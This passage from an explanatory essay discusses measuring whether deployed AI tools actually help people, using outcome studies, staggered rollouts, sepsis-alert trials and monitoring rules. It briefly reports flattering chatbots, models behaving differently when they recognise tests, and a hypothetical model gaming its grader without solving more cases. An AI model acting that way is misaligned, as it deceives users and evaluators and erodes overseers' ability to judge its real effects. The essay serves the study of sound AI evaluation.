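Ratings still have advantages over other measures. OpenAI noticed its mistake within two days of the full release, partly through user feedback, whereas the Swedish researchers had to wait two years to count interval cancers. Users also know things that graders don't. A grader can see that a chatbot suggested restarting the router, but only the user knows that this was the third time and that it didn't work. As OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

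Ratings are most informative when the user has already seen the result. A programmer who has just run the code can judge it well, but someone who has just read marriage advice can only say how it felt to read. Ratings provide little information when people can't perceive the difference at all, as with the Kenyan patients, who were equally satisfied with and without AI Consult. People also give fewer ratings once they use a tool routinely.

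Asking users more specific questions might help. In one of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, people rated the flattering chatbot higher than the neutral one for emotional support but not for information, a distinction that a single thumbs-up button can't record. Such questions won't work for everyone, though, since many of Cheng and colleagues' participants described a flattering model as "objective" or "fair".

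### Asking for feedback after the consequences

*RLHS* (Liang et al., 2025) proposes changing when people give feedback. Evaluators normally rate an answer right after reading it, so they have to guess how well the advice will turn out, and the answer itself can influence that guess. In RLHS, evaluators see a simulation of what happens to someone who follows the advice before they rate it. Training then rewards the model for answers that people approve of in hindsight.

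A shopper might ask a chatbot whether a cheap laptop can run a certain program. If the chatbot wrongly says yes, the answer will get a good rating because the shopper expects to save money. The same answer will get a bad rating if the evaluator first reads that the shopper bought the laptop and the program would not start.

Liang and colleagues tested the method in experiments with people and in simulations of three tasks where an AI advises a customer. Models trained with it left users significantly better off than models trained on immediate feedback, and users remained highly satisfied.

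The simulation is the method's weak point. If the model that simulates the consequences also wrongly predicts that the laptop can run the program, it will describe a happy customer, and training will reward the error. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold in many stages, as they do after career or medical advice. Bean and colleagues' simulated patients poorly predicted how real people fared, so simulated consequences may be unreliable here too.

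Waiting for the real consequences would avoid such errors, but it is slower and can miss problems that users never discover. The Claude users who had come to believe something false still gave a thumbs-up after acting on it. A simulation could in principle do better in such cases by showing the evaluator what the user never found out.

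## Tracking the outcomes of a deployed model

An organization that wants to know whether an AI tool helps people has to track real consequences at least some of the time. It has to choose an outcome, estimate how much of any change the tool caused, and work out who along the chain from developer to user was responsible. It also has to keep checking, because the tool and its users keep changing.

### Choosing the outcome

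A well-known case of a badly chosen outcome predates today's chatbots. Many American health systems use software to pick patients with complex needs for programs that give them extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used example. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the software gave each patient a risk score. It automatically identified patients in the 97th percentile or above for the program, and left the decision partly to the patient's doctor for those between the 55th and 96th.

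The score predicted what a patient's care would cost, and it was about equally accurate for Black and white patients. But health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, because Black patients are less likely to receive treatment. Black patients were therefore sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, they had 26 percent more chronic illnesses. Black patients made up 17.7 percent of those the software automatically selected, and the researchers calculated that they would have made up 46.5 percent without the bias.

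A hospital that monitored this software by comparing predicted costs with actual costs would have found nothing wrong. The fault appeared only when researchers compared the scores with illness separately for Black and white patients. The manufacturer confirmed the finding in data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mixture of costs and chronic conditions. This removed most of the bias by one measure. Cost had seemed a reasonable choice because sicker patients do tend to cost more. A company that tracks a chatbot by time spent or tickets closed is making a similar choice and needs to check its measure against something closer to what users need.

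Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, propose a general definition of what to measure, which they call utility:

utility = capability after use − capability before use

Mondal and Bhardwaj treat capability as a list of measurements, such as the quality of someone's decisions or how much they remember, and want each reported separately for each kind of user, goal and setting. In their hypothetical coding assistant, utility is +0.4 for senior engineers and −0.3 for junior ones. If 70 percent of a company's engineers were senior, the average would be +0.19, and a manager who saw only the average would not know that the tool was harming the juniors.

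The definition rightly concerns people instead of output, but subtracting a score taken before use from one taken after can mislead. Mondal and Bhardwaj call utility a counterfactual change, yet the earlier score does not show what would have happened without the AI, because people also change for other reasons. A student who scores 50 in September and 60 in December, after a term with an AI tutor, has a utility of +10. If ordinary homework would have brought the student to 65, the tutor left the student 5 points worse off.

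Mondal and Bhardwaj also allow a different "before" baseline, which is what the user can do without the tool at the same point in time. This removes the effect of ordinary progress, but it fails if using the tool has changed the user's unaided ability. In the Polish colonoscopy figures, utility is −3.1 points against the doctors' detection rate before they had AI, but +2.9 points against their later rate without it. Neither number is the effect of the AI, which depends on how the same doctors would have done at the later date if they had never used it. Mondal and Bhardwaj also recommend comparing people who work alone with people who work with AI, which can supply that counterfactual if people are randomly assigned to the two groups.

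### Estimating the effect

The most reliable design is to give the tool to a random half of the users, clinics or offices and compare outcomes. The Kenyan trial showed that such an experiment can still be too small, and METR's second trial showed that people may refuse to work without the tool.

A staggered rollout avoids some of the refusals, because everyone gets the tool eventually. Many organizations introduce software in stages anyway, and the offices still waiting can serve as the comparison group. For example, a company could give an AI assistant to half of its customer support offices first and record the share of cases that staff fail to resolve.

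| Unresolved cases | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offices with the assistant | 10% | 8% | −2 points |
| Offices still waiting | 10% | 9% | −1 point |

The rate fell by two points in offices with the assistant (the first row), but it also fell by one point in offices without it, perhaps because the company had fixed a billing fault that generated difficult cases. The assistant's estimated effect is therefore a reduction of one point, half of what the first row alone would suggest. This is the difference-in-differences method that Dranove and colleagues used to study heart surgery, and it depends on the same assumption about trends.

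The method also needs a lot of data because each of the four measured rates it combines has its own chance error. The formula used earlier for heart attack deaths, extended to four rates, shows that the company would need about 26,300 cases in each cell of the table, or 105,000 in all, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a one-point effect. A randomized comparison of 8 percent with 9 percent would need about 24,400 cases in all. Both numbers rise if cases from the same office tend to have similar outcomes.

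If managers give the assistant first to the offices that had the worst month, those offices will probably improve even if the assistant is useless, because part of a very bad month is usually bad luck. Choosing the order at random prevents this bias.

Researchers in Saudi Arabia tested alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, by turning them on in hospital wards in a random order. The trial, called SCREEN, ran in five hospitals from October 2019 to July 2021, according to Critical Care Reviews. The software used a simple rule, not a trained model. It alerted nurses and doctors when a patient had at least two of three warning signs in breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state. On wards where the alerts were not yet turned on, the same software ran without alerting staff.

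Before adjustment, 3.2 percent of the 29,442 patients on wards with alerts died in the hospital within 90 days, compared with 3.1 percent of the 30,613 patients on wards without them. After adjustment, the risk of death was 15 percent lower with alerts (95 percent interval from 7 to 23 percent lower).

The crude comparison is misleading because, in a staggered rollout, later patients are more likely to be in wards using the tool. Most patients without alerts came early in the trial, and most patients with alerts came late, when the pandemic had changed who was in the hospital. In the group with alerts, 11.8 percent had Covid on admission, compared with 5.2 percent in the group without. In a simplified example of this effect, three groups of wards each have 1,000 patients per period, the tool prevents a quarter of deaths, and an epidemic doubles the underlying death rate from period 3 on.

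| Period | Groups with the tool | Deaths with the tool | Deaths without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | – | 2% |
| 2 | One | 1.5% | 2% |
| 3 | Two | 3% | 4% |
| 4 | All three | 3% | – |
| All periods | | 2.75% | 2.33% |

The tool helps in both periods that allow a comparison, but appears harmful in the last row. Comparing wards within the same period removes this error. SCREEN's adjusted figure, which does something close to this, is the better estimate, but it relies on a statistical model to separate the effect of the alerts from the effect of a pandemic that did not affect every ward equally.

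Besides the change in deaths, patients on wards with alerts had higher adjusted odds of starting dialysis (odds ratio 1.20) and of catching *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection that antibiotics can bring on (1.30). A hospital that tracked only deaths would miss these possible harms.

If an organization has neither randomized nor staged its rollout, it can compare users with non-users and adjust for the differences it has recorded, though this method has the limits seen in New York's surgical death rates. Reviews of sepsis alerts suggest that a study's design may greatly affect its estimate. *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care* combined 36 studies, 30 of them not randomized, and estimated that alerts reduced the risk of death by 29 percent (interval 19 to 38). Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck (2025), in *The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis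 on Mortality*, pooled only the seven randomized trials that preceded SCREEN. Their odds ratio for death was 0.84 (interval 0.60 to 1.18), so the trials did not establish a benefit. The two results are statistically compatible. But in the trials that reported time to antibiotics, patients with alerts got them only about five minutes sooner on average, which makes a large reduction in deaths hard to explain.

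### How alerts distort their own records

Hospitals with sepsis software have detailed logs of every alert and what staff did about it. Judging the software by comparing patients whose alerts staff answered with patients whose alerts they ignored can show a benefit where none exists.

In a hypothetical ward, staff receive 2,000 alerts, half on quiet shifts and half on busy ones, and answering an alert does nothing for the patient. On quiet shifts 10 percent of the patients die, and on busy shifts 15 percent do, because staff have less time for each patient. Staff answer 800 of the alerts on quiet shifts and 300 on busy ones. Among the 1,100 patients whose alerts they answered, 125 die, or 11.4 percent. Among the other 900, 125 also die, or 13.9 percent. Answering appears to cut the death rate by 18 percent, but only because staff answer more alerts on quiet shifts, when fewer patients die.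 The bias can also make answering look worse than it is, if staff answer fastest for patients who already look very ill.

The fewer alerts staff answer, the less typical the answered ones are likely to be. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one American health system acknowledged only 13 percent of alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model in 2023. The paper contrasts that model with TREWS, a system from Johns Hopkins, and says a "prospective multisite trial" of TREWS showed fewer sepsis deaths. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes the TREWS research as a cohort study, which would mean that patients were not chosen at random to benefit from the system. Only three of the 11 studies in that review examined patient outcomes.

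Alerts also change the events they predict. Say software flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without early treatment. If staff treat them early and prevent half of those cases, the records will show that only 20 patients deteriorated. An analyst who compares the alerts with the records will conclude that 20 percent of the alerts were correct, when the true figure was 40 percent. The software's measured accuracy therefore falls as staff prevent more cases. If the developer retrains the model on these records, it will learn to underestimate the risk to similar patients who aren't treated early.

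Records can also make software look better than it is. The Epic model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87 percent of cases. That figure fell to 63 percent when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53 percent with only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Much of the model's apparent accuracy came from signs that the staff were already worried.

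SCREEN's silent alerts help with both problems. On wards still waiting for visible alerts, the software identified patients by the same rule without notifying staff, so the researchers could compare everyone who triggered an alert, whether or not staff responded. Within 12 hours, 14.4 percent of these patients received intravenous fluids on wards with visible alerts, compared with 6.8 percent on the silent wards. The groups were not completely separate, since nurses acknowledged alerts for about 12 percent of the patients in the silent group, probably because some patients moved between wards.

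### Dividing the credit and the blame

Even a perfect estimate of a tool's effect doesn't show which part of the tool, or of the organization around it, produced the effect. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, warn that people attribute results to a model when workflow or incentives caused them. Their example is a public rail operator that buys an AI system to rank applicants for safety-critical jobs. A hurried recruiter may interview whoever is at the top of the list. The outcome then depends on the ranking, the screen that displays it, and how much time the operator gives its recruiters.

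At Penda Health, one organization built the software, ran the clinics and phoned the patients. More often a different party holds each part of the evidence. For a hiring tool built on another company's language model, a typical division might look like this:

| | Can usually see | Usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Requests to the model and its responses | What the recruiter saw or decided |
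| Product builder | Rankings and clicks | How well the new employees did |
| Rail operator | Whom it hired and how long they stayed | Why the model ranked applicants as it did |
| Recruiter | The reasons for each decision | What happened at other employers |

None of the parties in the table can see how the rejected applicants would have done. The party with the best data may also have a stake in the result. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes this conflict of interest in automated driving. One study covered 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo's cars without a human driver and compared their crash rates with those of human drivers. The comparison was possible because the study had Waymo's own mileage data, which public crash databases lack. Lin and colleagues do not reject such studies, but they want the methods to be open and, where possible,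 want outsiders to repeat the studies.

An organization can learn what each part contributes by changing one part at random and leaving the others alone. The support company from the earlier example could test a new model with and without extra training for its staff. Suppose it found these rates of unresolved cases:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Without staff training | 10% | 9.5% |
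| With staff training | 9% | 7% |

Together the two changes are worth 3 points. The new model accounts for half a point if it arrives before the training and 2 points if it arrives after, so there is no single correct share to credit to the model's developer. The company can still learn from the experiment that buying the model without training the staff would waste most of the benefit.

When something goes wrong, the practical question is who could have prevented it, as with Medicare's readmissions rule. Answering it requires at least a record of which version of the model produced an answer, what the user saw and what the user did next. Most outcome data don't include these details. Without them, as Mondal and Bhardwaj point out, monitoring may reveal that a clinical AI system failed but not whether the fault was in the model, in how clinicians used it or in the local workflow.

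### Monitoring after launch

An estimate made at launch goes out of date as the model, the users and their tasks change. Most organizations therefore rely on data that accumulates as the system runs, such as error logs, complaints and incident reports.

Lin and colleagues argue that outcome data can support a comparison only if someone explains how the data relate to the claim. California, for example, has required companies testing self-driving cars to report how often they had to disengage the automation. One company may test on empty suburban roads and another in city traffic, so a low number is not necessarily a sign of a safe car, though reporters and analysts could easily read it as one. Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract," in which evaluators specify the capability they mean, the outcome they measured, how many opportunities it had to occur, the setting, how the data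 were gathered and what the result is being compared with.

Comparing chatbots requires the same care. If one chatbot has 40 reported incidents in a month from 8 million conversations and another has 10 from 1 million, the first has more incidents, but the second has a higher rate, at 10 per million conversations compared with 5. The second still might not be worse, because the first company might make incidents harder to report or the second chatbot's users might ask about more dangerous things.

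Voluntary feedback tends to dwindle. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes a chatbot that answers questions about patients' records at a university hospital in Brussels. During a one-month pilot, 28 physicians rated 47 of 815 replies, or 5.8 percent. After the hospital made the chatbot available to all its clinicians, 1,028 people used it over five months but rated fewer than 1 percent of its replies. Griot and colleagues think the volunteers in the pilot were unusually keen and knew they were being studied.

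They suggest reviewing a random sample of conversations, or having a second model look for unsafe replies. A random sample is better than ratings because it includes the many users who don't leave ratings, but reviewing it still measures output quality. The Brussels team deliberately collected no patient outcomes because it wanted to find out whether clinicians would use the chatbot.

The Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University, plans to collect evidence about use more systematically by running large shared tests, so that each organization doesn't have to build its own. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes a "testing sandbox" in which large panels of people would do realistic tasks with commercial AI systems and report how they used the tool, adapted it or gave up on it. A "metrics hub" would turn the results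 into regular indicators of usefulness, friction and resilience. Testing with real people would capture much of what simulated users miss. However, FRAME would study high-stakes risks through safe stand-in tasks, so its results would share some of the limits of Bean and colleagues' study, in which nobody was actually ill.

*CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027) describes a procedure that an organization could follow for its own system, using the example of a school considering a classroom chatbot.

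1. **Contextualize.** Evaluators ask school leaders, teachers and the community what matters to them. One worry is that teachers and students will defer to the chatbot.
2. **Identify.** They turn the worry into something observable, such as whether teachers stop reviewing the chatbot's material.
3. **Represent.** People use the chatbot in realistic conditions while the evaluators collect data.
4. **Compare.** The evaluators analyze the data for signs of the problem.
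5. **Learn.** They report the results in terms the school can act on.
6. **Extend.** The school keeps monitoring as conditions change.

Starting with the people affected makes a school less likely to track whatever is easiest to count, which was the mistake with the care-management software. The procedure doesn't by itself show what caused a change. If teachers review less material after the school introduces the chatbot, larger classes could be the reason. Schwartz and colleagues mention quasi-experimental tests, which could supply a comparison group, but a school could complete all six stages without a comparison group.

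### Legal duties to monitor

The European Union's AI Act requires some monitoring of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education and medicine. Providers must collect and analyze data on a system's performance for as long as it is in use (Article 72) and report serious incidents to the authorities (Article 73). Organizations that use the systems must also monitor them (Article 26). The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025.

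*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) says that the United States has no general requirement of this kind. Medical devices, which include some AI tools, are an exception. Their manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration about deaths and serious injuries the devices may have caused. In September 2025 the agency asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use.

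Incident reports can alert people to harms, but they don't show how many of those harms would have happened anyway, and they leave out benefits. Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that AI oversight as a whole is similarly biased toward avoiding harm. They propose that independent bodies certify AI systems on evidence of good outcomes, so that buyers can tell a helpful product from one that merely complies with the rules. A certifier would face every difficulty described above, including the need for a comparison group, but certification might help with the conflict of interest, since the company selling the product would no longer be the only judge of its effects.

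### Objections to tracking outcomes

Developers object that a model may be obsolete before the results of its trial come out. This happened to all three models in Bean and colleagues' study. A trial can test access to a service rather than a particular model. The random assignment then stays in place while the developer updates the model, and the result applies to the service as people experience it. A company can also randomize each update by giving it to half of its offices a month early. That works for outcomes that appear within a month, such as an unresolved support case, but not for a cancer that surfaces two years later.

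Mondal and Bhardwaj answer the related complaint about cost by arguing that the cost of evaluation should be compared with the cost of the harms it prevents. This argument is persuasive for a hospital but less so for a tool that suggests recipes.

Privacy is a harder problem, because measuring outcomes can mean linking what people told a chatbot to their medical, school or employment records. To limit what it read, the Brussels team classified pilot conversations using only their titles and first messages. Randomizing whole clinics or offices reduces the problem, because researchers can compare totals for each group without reading a conversation or knowing who used the tool. But it also dilutes the measured effect, because the group includes people who don't use the tool. If only one person in five uses it and it helps each of them by one percentage point, the group's average improves by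 0.2 points. Detecting that takes about 25 times as many people as detecting a one-point improvement.

Outcome rates are poorly suited to measuring the risk of rare disasters. When an event has not occurred in n independent cases, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n. A million conversations without a disaster are thus compatible with a rate of 3 per million, which would mean 300 disasters a day for a service with 100 million daily conversations. Lin and colleagues report that it takes hundreds of millions of miles to demonstrate a difference in severe crashes between self-driving cars and human drivers. For the worst harms, such as help with a biological weapon, even one case is unacceptable.

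Developers have to look for such dangers before release, by testing what a model can do and will agree to do. A weakness of these output measures is that advanced models increasingly recognize tests and behave differently in them, as Papakonstantinou and colleagues note. Tests before release and monitoring afterward can each catch problems the other misses, but neither provides strong evidence of safety for the rarest harms.

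Finally, a good outcome can come from an unacceptable process. If the rail operator's software ranked young women lower, and fewer new employees quit within a year as a result, the operator's outcome data would show a success. The discrimination would be just as wrong if the prediction were accurate. Mondal and Bhardwaj accept this point, and want outside auditors to check a system's process against the standards of its field. They don't want auditors to rely on the system's own explanations, since research has shown that a model's stated reasoning can differ from what produced its answer.

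### Using output measures between outcome studies

A developer that changes its model every few weeks can't run an outcome study each time. Mondal and Bhardwaj suggest using quick output measures for everyday decisions and periodically checking those measures against outcomes in real use. They compare this to the way medical researchers validate a biomarker, such as a blood test result, before using it instead of measuring the disease itself.

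It is not enough to show that conversations with good grades tend to end well. Easy questions get good grades and also tend to end well, so the two would go together even if better answers made no difference. The developer needs to know whether a change that raises the grades also improves the outcome. That takes several changes, each with its own randomized comparison. For the support company, the results might look like this:

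| Update | Change in average grade | Change in unresolved cases |
|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | −0.4 points |
| B | +10 | −1.1 points |
| C | +6 | −0.5 points |
| D | +8 | +0.3 points |

Judging from the first three updates, each extra point on the grade lowers the rate of unresolved cases by about 0.1 points. Update D raised the rate, although the company would have expected it to fall by 0.8 points. Without a randomized comparison, the company would have announced an improvement. In this example, the company had started training the model on the grader's scores before update D, so the model had learned to get higher grades without resolving more cases.

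Goodhart's law predicts this kind of failure, and OpenAI's use of thumbs-up data in both training and release tests carried the same risk. The grade can also stop tracking outcomes when the model isn't trained on it. If the company opens the assistant to customers who read less carefully, a thorough answer that used to solve the problem may go unread. If nearly every answer already gets full marks, the grade can't show further progress or a slight decline. A redesigned screen can hide the part of the answer that mattered.

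Validation also takes a lot of data. Detecting an effect of 0.4 points takes about six times as many cases as detecting an effect of one point, and with only a few updates, the estimated relationship between grades and outcomes will be rough. Only services with very many users can check this relationship often. A smaller organization can use a result from elsewhere if its users, tasks and product are similar, and save its own outcome studies for the changes most likely to change that relationship. It should also keep one set of grades out of training, because a gap between those grades and the ones used in training is an early sign that the model is learning to get higher grades without producing better work.
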